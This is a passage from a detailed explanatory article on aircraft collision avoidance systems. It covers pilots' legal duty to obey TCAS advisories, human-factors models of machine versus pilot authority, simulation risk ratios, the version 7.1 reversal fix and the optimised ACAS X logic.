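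European Union law requires pilots to obey the advisory. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has kept the European rule and publishes it as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. The rule's duties closely match ICAO's. The European Commission moved the rule from an equipment regulation, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), to the common rules of the air because it was critical to safety for both pilots and controllers. The equipment regulation, as amended in 2025, requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers to have TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, a member of the ACAS X family. Their operators must train crews to use it.

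US law still permits but does not require a pilot to leave a clearance in response to an advisory. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) advises crews to respond immediately and to put the advisory ahead of any controller's instruction. The FAA states that this guidance does not have the force of law.

| | ICAO procedures | European rule | US regulation and guidance |
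|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Depends on national law | Binding | Regulation permits, guidance advises |
| Following TCAS against a controller | Required | Required | Advised |
| Exception for danger to the aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for traffic in sight | No | No | Yes, under strict conditions |
| Opposite response | Prohibited | Prohibited | Advised against |

A US pilot who sees the other aircraft may decline an advisory only if the crew can ensure separation by "definitive visual acquisition". The FAA advises crews to follow the advisory unless they have no doubt that they are looking at the right aircraft, it poses no collision hazard and nothing else complicates the situation. A crew that declines takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked manufacturers, in *SIB 2013-11R1*, to ensure that flight manuals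 do not let pilots rely on a sighting that may contradict an advisory.

The American exception could spare a crew an unnecessary manoeuvre, but it relies on a judgement that pilots have got badly wrong. In another case from EUROCONTROL's bulletin, the pilot of a BAe 146 could see a 747 descending on a TCAS order. The descent was hard to detect because the 747's nose was still pointing up, and the controller had given misleading information about the 747's height. The BAe 146 pilot descended despite a TCAS order to climb, and the aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally. The FAA itself warns that crews may be unable to judge in real time whether an advisory reflects a valid threat.

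### The case against compulsion

After the BFU published its final report, a letter in FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, called compulsory obedience "misguided". The letter argued that a mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work, and that TCAS logic fails in some conflicts among three or more aircraft. ICAO's 1997 objectives acknowledge that TCAS may send a crew towards another aircraft that it does not yet class as a threat, and revise the advisory only when that aircraft becomes one.

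This is a good reason to test the logic before making it compulsory, but it does not show that pilots would do better by choosing for themselves. A crew would have to recognise within seconds that TCAS was wrong, usually without knowing what it had instructed the other crew to do. Controllers would not necessarily know better either. EUROCONTROL estimated in 2002 that TCAS data on the height of nearby aircraft was at least four times as accurate and four times as recent as a controller's. That supports following TCAS over the controller when they disagree about height, although better data does not guarantee a correct decision.

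### Showing advisories on controllers' screens

With an automatic link, controllers could learn of an advisory without waiting for a busy crew to radio them. TCAS equipment already had this function in 2002, but the BFU found that it was not yet in use. In 2003 ICAO planned to study whether aircraft could send advisories to controllers through radar or through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. The BFU's 2004 final report recommended an automatic link, according to FlightGlobal.

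Such a link would probably have helped in the encounter between the ATR and the 737, because the controller could have seen that both aircraft had advisories. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the Überlingen collision. The controller first ordered the descent before there was any advisory, and his radar might have refreshed too slowly to stop him from repeating the order. He might also have missed the information once he had turned back to the Airbus.

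Authorities would also have to decide whether an advisory shown on the controller's screen should bar the controller from giving instructions, since the present ban begins when the pilot reports the advisory. According to the FAA's 2024 guidance, controllers in the United States are still not automatically informed of advisories.

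## Theories of when a machine should decide

ICAO gave TCAS instructions priority over the controller's in response to accidents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, had long looked for a more general way to divide decisions between people and machines. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) recounts a 1997 conference debate about whether anyone could ever do so rationally. Two kinds of argument bear on TCAS. The first compares how often a person and a machine go wrong and how much harm their errors do. The second holds that two crews in the same encounter need the same rule, even if the machine is not always the better judge.

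### Comparing the cost of errors

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test weights the consequences of each outcome by its probability. Using the test requires knowing how common failures are, how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions.

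In collision avoidance, a miss is any failure to make the right manoeuvre in time, including acting late or going the wrong way. A false alarm is a needless manoeuvre. If a correct decision costs nothing, the expected loss per encounter is

L = p × m × C + (1 − p) × f × N

where p is the probability of a collision if nobody acts, m the probability that the decider misses a real threat, and f the probability that it manoeuvres needlessly when there is no threat. C is the cost of a collision and N the cost of a needless manoeuvre. With 1 standing for the pilot and 2 for the machine, the machine should decide when

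p × C × (m₁ − m₂) > (1 − p) × N × (f₂ − f₁)

The left side is the benefit of having the machine prevent collisions that the pilot would not, and the right side is the harm from the machine's additional needless manoeuvres.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one encounter in a million would end in a collision if nobody acted, and a collision is a million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. The machine misses 5 per cent of real threats and manoeuvres needlessly in 10 per cent of harmless encounters. The pilot manoeuvres needlessly in 2 per cent of harmless encounters, but misses 10 per cent of real threats with 60 seconds to act and 40 per cent with 20 seconds. The machine decides almost instantly, so its figures are the same at both times. The table gives the losses in units of one needless manoeuvre.

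| Situation | Pilot's expected loss | Machine's expected loss | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds available | 0.12 | 0.15 | Pilot |
| 20 seconds available | 0.42 | 0.15 | Machine |
| 20 seconds, machine's false alarms rise to 40 per cent | 0.42 | 0.45 | Pilot |
| 20 seconds, one needless manoeuvre in 100,000 causes a collision | 0.62 | 1.15 | Pilot |

With a minute to spare, the pilot is the better choice, because making fewer needless manoeuvres outweighs missing more real threats. With 20 seconds, the machine is clearly better unless it raises false alarms in more than about 37 per cent of harmless encounters. In the last row, the false-alarm rate is back at its original value, but needless manoeuvres occasionally cause collisions. Even if only one in 100,000 does so, needless manoeuvres become eleven times as harmful on average, which makes the pilot the better choice. An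 argument for obeying TCAS therefore has to include the collisions that obeying it might cause as well as those it prevents.

### Warning a person or acting directly

The formula assumes that someone carries out the machine's decision. TCAS relies on a pilot for that, and the pilot may be slow or refuse. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled the difference using examples from driving. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Its chance of preventing an accident is

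- with a warning: P(it detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver has not acted) × P(the driver responds)
- with automatic braking: P(it detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver has not acted)

The model assumes that the two detection functions fail independently and that the brakes work. If the detection functions worked 95 and 99 per cent of the time and drivers responded to 80 per cent of warnings, warnings would prevent 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent. Automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as warnings in this model, because drivers cannot respond to more than 100 per cent of warnings. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS is meant to raise their response rate without giving the machine the controls.

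False alarms are equally likely whether the machine warns the driver or acts by itself, but they do more harm when it acts. A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. A system that acts by itself can wait longer.

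In the second example, a driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering for a while ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer has misjudged the traffic, it blocks a safe lane change and the driver cannot override it.

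Inagaki and two colleagues had tested both cases in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection in the lane-change case, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. Auto GCAS resembles the braking case because it pulls up when the pilot has not, while flight-envelope protection resembles the lane-change case because it blocks a command. But airline pilots are much better trained than ordinary drivers, so they may react differently.

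### When authority should pass to the machine

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses "trading of control" to mean that a person and a computer take turns being responsible for a function. The transfer is machine-initiated if the computer decides when it happens. The simplest trigger is a critical event that the designers defined in advance, such as an imminent collision with the ground.

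The engineer William Rouse, quoted by Inagaki, argued in 1988 for letting the machine decide when to help. A person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it, so the people who most need help are the least able to ask for it. Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to hand over another task. Other experiments tested conditions closer to an emergency. Computer-initiated transfers worked better when workload changed abruptly, and tired people often failed to switch on automation they were supposed to use.

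Inagaki describes authority with a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped develop. Up to level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because it suggests one action and leaves the pilot to carry it out. Auto GCAS rises to level 6 when the pilot does not respond to its warning.

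This scale ranks what a machine does, so it doesn't account for rules that require a person to obey the machine. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), Inagaki still described an advisory as something a pilot may disregard when sure it is wrong, although ICAO had tightened its procedures in 2003. A compulsory instruction may have as much practical authority as an automatic manoeuvre if pilots comply.

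Inagaki worked out the theory most fully for engine failure during takeoff. The crew must stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1. Once it reaches V1 they must continue, because it may no longer be able to stop on the runway. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and act. According to an FAA analysis cited in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006), inappropriate decisions to stop above V1 caused 58 per cent of the overruns after rejected takeoffs between 1959 and 1990.

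Inagaki's model allows for false engine alerts and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate. It then compares the expected losses once an alert has sounded. The result depends on speed:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is genuine.
- Between these speeds, the better decider depends on the circumstances.

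The model also shows that the pilot could keep the decision throughout the takeoff only with a different display. An "Engine failure" alert means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it with little time to decide. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a flight simulator, this significantly reduced overruns but did not eliminate them. No overruns occurred when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff. TCAS already has this more direct kind of display, since it tells pilots to climb or descend instead of only reporting a threat.

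Inagaki argued that in a TCAS encounter, the 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach are enough for a pilot to grasp the situation, check the warning and start a manoeuvre. This seems optimistic, because the pilot is supposed to respond within five seconds, which leaves little time for checking. At Überlingen, five men in a cockpit had 36 seconds and did not resolve the contradiction between TCAS and the controller. But if Inagaki is even partly right, shortage of time is not enough reason to make TCAS compulsory.

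### Why both crews need the same rule

The coordination argument considers how two aircraft's manoeuvres combine, which a comparison of single deciders leaves out. Suppose two aircraft with TCAS approach each other at the same height. TCAS orders aircraft A to climb and aircraft B to descend, while a controller tells each to do the reverse. If both crews respond at once, each manoeuvre changes that aircraft's height by about 710 feet, as in the earlier worked example.

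| | B obeys TCAS (descends) | B obeys the controller (climbs) |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys TCAS (climbs)** | About 1,420 feet apart | Both climb, with no separation gained |
| **A obeys the controller (descends)** | Both descend, with no separation gained | About 1,420 feet apart |

Two crews can avoid a collision if both follow the controller or both follow TCAS, but they are in danger if each follows a different one. A uniform rule is therefore useful even if controllers choose the better direction more often than TCAS does, because it is safer for both crews to follow the worse plan than to mix the two.

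It also means that, in this kind of conflict, partial obedience to TCAS can be more dangerous than having every crew follow the controller. If each crew independently obeys TCAS with probability a, the chance that one obeys and the other doesn't is 2a(1 − a). That is zero when nobody obeys TCAS, 50 per cent when half of crews do, and still 18 per cent when 90 per cent do. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often crews actually comply.

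The facts of Überlingen fit the table only in part. The controller instructed the Tupolev to descend but gave the Boeing no instruction, so following the controller would have meant staying level for the Boeing. The advisories came 36 seconds before the collision, close to the 35 seconds in the worked example, so its figures serve as rough estimates for the climb:

| | Boeing obeys TCAS (descends) | Boeing follows only the controller (stays level) |
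|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS (climbs)** | About 1,400 feet apart | About 700 feet apart |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller (descends)** | Collision, as happened | About 1,100 feet apart |

Only one of the two mixed responses was fatal. When a controller instructs only one aircraft, the danger comes from a crew that moves in the direction TCAS has assigned to the other aircraft. The ban on opposite responses has no exceptions because a crew that does the opposite of what TCAS instructs cancels the separation the other crew is creating, whereas a crew that stays level only fails to add to it.

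The Boeing's captain had no instruction from the controller, so he could have reached the bottom right cell only by following a rule to ignore TCAS whenever he was under air traffic control. Such a rule would remove the protection of TCAS just when a controller had overlooked a conflict. TCAS units can also send complementary orders to both cockpits almost at once, while a controller has to radio one crew and then the other. Under the coordination argument, crews need a common rule, and these practical differences favour a rule of following TCAS.

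In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (2006), Sheridan and Nadler list Überlingen among 37 accidents and label it as a pilot's decision to follow air traffic control over TCAS. That label covers only one crew's choice, which was fatal only in combination with the other crew's. The accident better fits the review's broader finding that poor design of the human-machine system lay behind almost all of the accidents.

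Coordination between aircraft is only part of the reason to obey a TCAS advisory, because in most encounters only one crew receives one. A pilot who refuses it then does not disrupt a second TCAS manoeuvre, so the case for obeying depends on whether the system or the pilot is more likely to be right. Auto GCAS and flight-envelope protection have to be justified entirely on that basis, since avoiding the ground or a stall does not require coordination with another aircraft.

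### The pilot is responsible

Taking a decision away from pilots may seem unfair, because they are legally responsible for their aircraft. Under the researcher Charles Billings's widely used principles for "human-centred automation", which ICAO reproduced in a training manual, humans must be in command because they bear ultimate responsibility for safety. But in 1992 Billings allowed automation to take command in "pre-defined situations". Inagaki noted in 2006 that nobody had fully settled which situations these were. An imminent mid-air collision is a plausible candidate, because designers can define it in advance and TCAS can detect it.

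Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if a person had too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold them responsible merely because they had formal authority. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) proposes a way to measure responsibility. A person gets a low score when the automation is much better at detecting the problem and the person therefore mostly relies on it.

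*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the measure to a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is so reliable that the container is almost certainly empty. Checking by hand has an expected cost of about 750 shekels, compared with well under one shekel for starting the cleaning at once. The operator should therefore always follow the alert, even when they suspect it is false, so their measured responsibility is zero. By the same reasoning, a crew that has to follow nearly every advisory contributes little to the choice between climbing and descending.

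A court need not accept such a measure. Amy Pritchett believes that current aviation regulations leave a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility (*Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Aerospace America). Inagaki suggests that a machine may take life-saving action without an order at the time if the operator approved such action beforehand. This works well for a pilot who chooses to switch a system on, but it is less convincing for an airline pilot, who has to accept the TCAS rule as a condition of the job. It would be fairer for the law to protect a pilot who obeys in good faith, since the regulator chose the rule.

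### The pilot may know something the machine does not

TCAS does not account for a crew's intention to level off, or for an aircraft being too high to climb any further. If pilots could reliably recognise needless advisories, letting them refuse would prevent many unnecessary manoeuvres. In the illustrative example, a million encounters produce about 100,000 needless advisories and roughly one that is needed. Refusing all the needless ones would avoid 100,000 units of loss, but refusing the needed one would add a million. The benefit therefore disappears if pilots refuse more than about one in ten of the needed advisories.

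How well pilots can do that depends on what they know. They can usually judge whether their own aircraft can climb, which supports the exception for manoeuvres that would endanger it. They are much worse at judging another aircraft's path by eye, as the near-collision in Japan showed.

People may also disagree because their values differ, and better information would not settle that. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, a person whose values differ from the designers' has reason to rely less on the automation, even when it detects threats better. A crew more worried than the designers about injuring passengers in a needless manoeuvre might reasonably want fewer advisories. A compulsory rule imposes one way of weighing these risks on everyone, so regulators must be able to defend it.

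### Pilots who do not decide may lose skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automation may add to the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Inagaki reviewed experiments in which people working with constantly high levels of automation lost manual skill, became less vigilant and understood the situation less well. One remedy is to return control to the person from time to time, but switching too often disrupts performance.

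The objection that automation erodes pilots' skills has limited force against TCAS, because pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves. Advisories are also so rare that, whether or not pilots must obey them, they get little practice at resolving imminent collisions. Simulator training can provide that practice, and crews need it as much to obey promptly as to decide well. Skill loss is a more serious concern for automation that works throughout a flight, because pilots may come to depend on it and then have to fly without it when it fails.

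## Computer simulations and mathematical proofs

Mid-air collisions are too rare to show whether one collision avoidance system is better than another. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore simulate dangerous encounters on a computer, run each one with and without the system, and compare the outcomes. These simulations supply the large sets of encounters that the two accident reports lacked. But someone has to decide in advance how the simulated pilots behave, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

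### Building encounters from radar data

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. Researchers build one by finding such encounters in radar recordings and fitting probability distributions to the aircraft's speeds, heights, turns and climbs. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used a model of US airspace based on nine months of radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. One part of the model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another moves the aircraft forward in small steps, with random changes of turn or climb. Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter.

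A simulator then runs encounters drawn from the model. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the simulator at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has worked on TCAS since the 1970s. The simulator uses the same certified code as the units on real aircraft and adds realistic sensor errors. Each aircraft follows a scripted path until it receives an advisory, and then follows a model of the pilot's response. In 2007 the laboratory's computers could run a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

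The simulators count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, any gap that remains at such a distance is luck, and engineers usually assume that one near collision in ten would be a real one. The definition is strict: the two airliners over Japan in 2001, about 130 feet apart, fell just outside it. The risk ratio is

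risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

over the same set of encounters. A ratio of 0.02 means that TCAS removes 98 per cent of the risk. The top of the fraction includes near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent and also those that it induces between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The ratio therefore already counts collisions caused by obeying TCAS, as the expected-value test requires.

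Near collisions are uncommon even in these encounters. Without TCAS, 0.3 per cent of encounters in the model that Espindle and colleagues used end in a near collision. With TCAS on both aircraft and pilots who follow its instructions, 500,000 ordinary samples would produce only about 24 near collisions, too few for a precise comparison. The researchers therefore sampled dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gave each one less weight in the result, a technique called importance sampling.

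### What the risk ratios are

The table gives risk ratios for encounters in which both aircraft carry TCAS version 7.0. The row for the 2008 US model comes from Espindle and colleagues, and the other rows come from Zeitlin and colleagues. MITRE is the research organisation that developed the original TCAS logic.

| Encounter model | Simulated by | Both pilots respond promptly | One pilot does not respond |
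|---|---|---|---|
| Older US model | MITRE | 0.023 | 0.097 |
| US model of 2008 | Lincoln Laboratory | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| European model | Lincoln Laboratory | 0.020 | 0.231 |
| ICAO model | Lincoln Laboratory | 0.010 | 0.422 |

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives ICAO's target risk ratio as 0.04 when both aircraft have a collision avoidance system and 0.18 when only one does. When pilots responded promptly, TCAS version 7.0 met the 0.04 target in every model. Against aircraft without TCAS, it met the 0.18 target in the 2008 US model (0.12) but missed it in the European model (0.23) and ICAO's (0.29).

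Differences in airspace explain part of this variation. Between 60 and 75 per cent of aircraft in the US encounters were flying level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones. TCAS has more trouble with an aircraft that is climbing or descending, because its estimate of vertical speed lags behind the real one. American aircraft had encounters seven times as often as European aircraft, but these were easier to resolve.

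The results also depend on the simulator. A European team ran the ICAO model with one unresponsive pilot and obtained a ratio of 0.11, whereas Lincoln Laboratory had obtained 0.42. Zeitlin and colleagues report both figures without explaining the difference. The ratios for imperfect pilots are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The assumption about how the pilot responds has the largest effect. The standard simulated pilot responds exactly as TCAS expects, after five seconds. Lincoln Laboratory's slow pilot waits nine seconds and climbs or descends at no more than 500 feet per minute. Zeitlin and colleagues give no risk ratio for slow pilots, but their other figures imply a minimum. When both pilots respond promptly, TCAS induces about 1.4 near collisions per billion flight hours. When both are slow, it induces about 100 times as many, or 140 per billion hours. The researchers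 assumed 300 per billion hours without TCAS, so induced near collisions alone make the risk ratio at least about 0.47. By this calculation, two slow pilots are more dangerous than one prompt pilot and one who ignores the advisory.

Kuchar and Drumm simulated TCAS on Global Hawk, a large military drone whose remote pilot receives and answers advisories over a radio link. The collision risk rose sharply once the delay in responding exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, and with enough delay it was higher than without TCAS.

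None of these studies gives a risk ratio for a pilot who consistently does the opposite of TCAS advisories, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. In the standard tests, the unresponsive pilot continues along the scripted path, which only sometimes runs against the advisory.

The European figures allow a rough estimate of how compliance affects the risk. If each crew responds with probability a, independently of the other, and TCAS makes no difference when neither responds, the risk ratio is

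a² × 0.02 + 2a(1 − a) × 0.23 + (1 − a)² × 1

This gives 0.07 when 90 per cent of crews respond and 0.37 when half do. About 96 per cent would have to respond to keep the figure below 0.04. The estimate also somewhat weakens the coordination argument for compulsory obedience. When one crew ignores its advisory, the encounter is about ten times as dangerous as when both obey, but the other crew's response still removes about three-quarters of the original risk.

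### The reversal weakness in version 7.0

Version 7.0 could reverse its orders when one of two TCAS-equipped aircraft moved the wrong way. Kuchar and Drumm list four conditions that had to hold:

1. The unit with priority, which is the one with the lower transponder address, had to start the reversal.
2. That unit had to predict that its current order would not produce enough separation.
3. It had to predict that the opposite order would.
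4. The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically, which was meant to prevent reversals just as they crossed in altitude.

The flaw was that, under the second condition, the unit's prediction assumed its own pilot was following the order. At Überlingen the Tupolev had priority, and its TCAS calculated that a climb would provide enough separation. That would have been true if the crew had been climbing, but they were descending. Because the calculation did not account for the descent, TCAS kept ordering a climb until the last few seconds.

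Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped. Its TCAS would have detected that descending was not working, but the two aircraft stayed vertically within 100 feet of each other as they descended, so the fourth condition would have blocked a reversal. A reversal would have ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the Boeing's captain to climb. Kuchar and Drumm presume that both would have complied. They also warn that a reversal would make many other encounters worse, because the pilots may have only a few seconds left to change direction.

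Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the TCAS II Version 7 logic in 1999 (Chludzinski, 1999, *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*). European modelling exposed a weakness in the logic in early 2000, a year before the near-collision in Japan and more than two years before Überlingen. EUROCONTROL then monitored real flights from 2001 to 2005 to see whether the problem occurred in practice. By 2006 researchers knew of twelve cases: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan.

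Two of the European cases happened at a single large airline within 14 months, during which it flew about 420,000 hours. Zeitlin and colleagues scaled this rate up to all European traffic and got nearly 60 cases a year. They estimated that 0.46 per cent of such cases would end in a collision, or about one collision every four years. Because the rate is based on only two cases, their 95 per cent range for the number of cases is wide, corresponding to anything from one collision a year to one every 30 years.

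The higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the simulations. Kuchar and Drumm estimate that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every three years without TCAS. If this one flaw caused a collision every four years, it would cancel most of the benefit shown by the risk ratios. Either the two cases were an unlucky cluster, or the encounter models contain too few crews who move against their advisories.

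### The repair and the misread advisory

Version 7.1 changes the reversal logic in two ways. TCAS now checks whether its own aircraft is moving as ordered and, if it is not, bases its prediction on the aircraft's actual vertical speed. It can also reverse its order when the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. Kuchar and Drumm conclude that the two changes together would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

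Lincoln Laboratory simulated pairs of aircraft in which one pilot ignored the advisory. Where the repair made a difference, it increased the vertical separation in 92 per cent of encounters. It prevented a near collision in 22 per cent and caused one in 2 per cent. In a set of encounters designed to reproduce the weakness, it prevented 46 per cent of near collisions when the other pilot responded promptly, but only about 10 per cent when that pilot responded slowly. It also helped less at low altitude, where advisories come so late that TCAS has little time to detect that a pilot is ignoring them.

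When a crew persists in going the wrong way, TCAS can now reverse its original instructions and send the other aircraft in the opposite direction. This change would very slightly increase the risk if all pilots obeyed TCAS, but Zeitlin and colleagues found that it becomes worthwhile once compliance falls below about 99 per cent, as it does in practice. So the engineers designed the new logic for pilots who disobey, even though ICAO had made obedience compulsory.

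The other fault that version 7.1 corrects was in the wording of an advisory. Version 7.0 had introduced the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told a climbing or descending pilot to reduce vertical speed to a rate shown on the instrument, such as 1,000 feet per minute. The designers wanted to let aircraft continue towards their cleared altitude at a safer rate. But the words do not specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed, and European monitoring found that more pilots than expected did the reverse of what was intended, for example by climbing faster. Version 7.1 replaces the order with "Level off, level off".

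Levelling off changes an aircraft's path more than slowing its climb or descent does, so it might bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one. Espindle and colleagues examined this using radar recordings from the busy airspace around Boston, and estimated that the new order would affect about 3.7 per cent of advisories there. In the encounters they could reproduce, the order increased separation and caused no additional advisories involving a third aircraft. However, they could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded cases, so the result offers limited reassurance.

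Version 7.1 makes only a small difference across all encounters. In the 2008 US model, the risk ratio fell from 0.0161 to 0.0159 with two responsive pilots and from 0.0985 to 0.0961 with one. The case for installing it was based on the danger of the rare encounters it fixes. FlightGlobal reported a European analysis that put the combined risk from both faults at one collision every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for an equipment hazard. Even one collision in 30 years would be more than twice the tolerable rate, so the case for the repair does not depend on the higher estimates.

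Authorities still took years to require version 7.1. In July 2008 EUROCONTROL urged the industry to adopt it as rapidly as possible, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared the collision risk of fifteen schedules, including a "late rush" in which most airlines waited until just before the deadline. The European regulation requiring the upgrade dates from 2011, eleven years after analysts found the reversal weakness. According to the maintenance company Duncan Aviation, ICAO also made the upgrade mandatory, but the FAA only encouraged it.

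### ACAS X: computing the rules

As the reversal weakness illustrates, changing one rule in hand-written logic can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. In the designs that led to ACAS X, engineers instead specified what they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation.

They describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a system chooses an action, the world changes partly at random, and the system chooses again. For ACAS Xa, the version that can replace TCAS on airliners, it has four parts:

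- The state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally.
- The actions are the same vertical advisories that TCAS uses, along with no advisory.
- The costs are very high for a near collision and much lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.
- The probabilities describe what may happen next. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, usually only slightly, and the pilot responds after a delay of random length.

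The computer starts from the moment of possible collision, where the cost of each state is known, and works backwards. At each earlier step it calculates

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here C(s, a) is the expected total cost of choosing advisory a in state s, and c(s, a) is its immediate cost. The sum covers every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, on the assumption that the system will choose the advisory a′ with the lowest expected total cost there. The results fill a large table, which manufacturers load onto the aircraft.

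Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. Early in an encounter, the chance of a near collision might be 0.2 per cent if ACAS X waits and 0.1 per cent if it immediately orders a climb. The expected penalty is then 2 points for waiting and 11 for the order, so ACAS X waits. If the other aircraft keeps approaching, the chances might rise to 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The expected penalty is now 50 points for waiting and 15 for the order, so ACAS X orders the climb. Under the optimised table, ACAS X also waits in some cases where the two aircraft are almost at the same height, until it becomes clearer which one will pass above the other.

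During a flight, ACAS X cannot determine the exact state because its sensors are imperfect. It averages the table's values over several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is, and selects the advisory with the best average. TCAS uses a single best estimate of the state. ACAS X follows the same coordination procedure as TCAS so that aircraft with either system can avoid each other.

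The method makes the designers' priorities explicit, but someone still has to judge how many needless advisories to accept for each near collision prevented. According to Katz and colleagues' review, the team spent 15 months adjusting the costs and retesting the logic. They also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and tested the system for nine months in ordinary US airspace.

### Gains over TCAS

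Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report Lincoln Laboratory's comparison of a late prototype of ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1:

| Measure | Encounters used | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 6 million from the US model | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 75 million from a broader safety set | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
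| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 100,000 based on the reversal weakness | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 from US radar monitoring | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Encounters with an altitude crossing | Same | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | Same | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X appears to be safer while interrupting pilots about half as often. Fewer alerts are a benefit in themselves and may also make pilots more willing to obey the rest. However, the 52 per cent figure is probably biased in favour of ACAS X. The US monitoring network records an encounter only when TCAS issues an advisory, so its data leave out encounters in which ACAS X would have alerted and TCAS did not. The reduction in near collisions does not have this bias, but it depends on simulated pilots.

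RTCA, the US organisation that develops standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. The FAA has since issued a technical standard that lets manufacturers build ACAS Xa units, and European operators may carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. In October 2025, however, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system, and they expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Other versions of ACAS X are for drones, and one for helicopters is in development.

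### What mathematicians have proved

Simulations can miss a rare failure because they only sample the possible encounters, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. But *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes a direct proof about the real ACAS X table as infeasible, because the table divides the possible states into 29,212,664 regions, which would create at least half a trillion cases to check.

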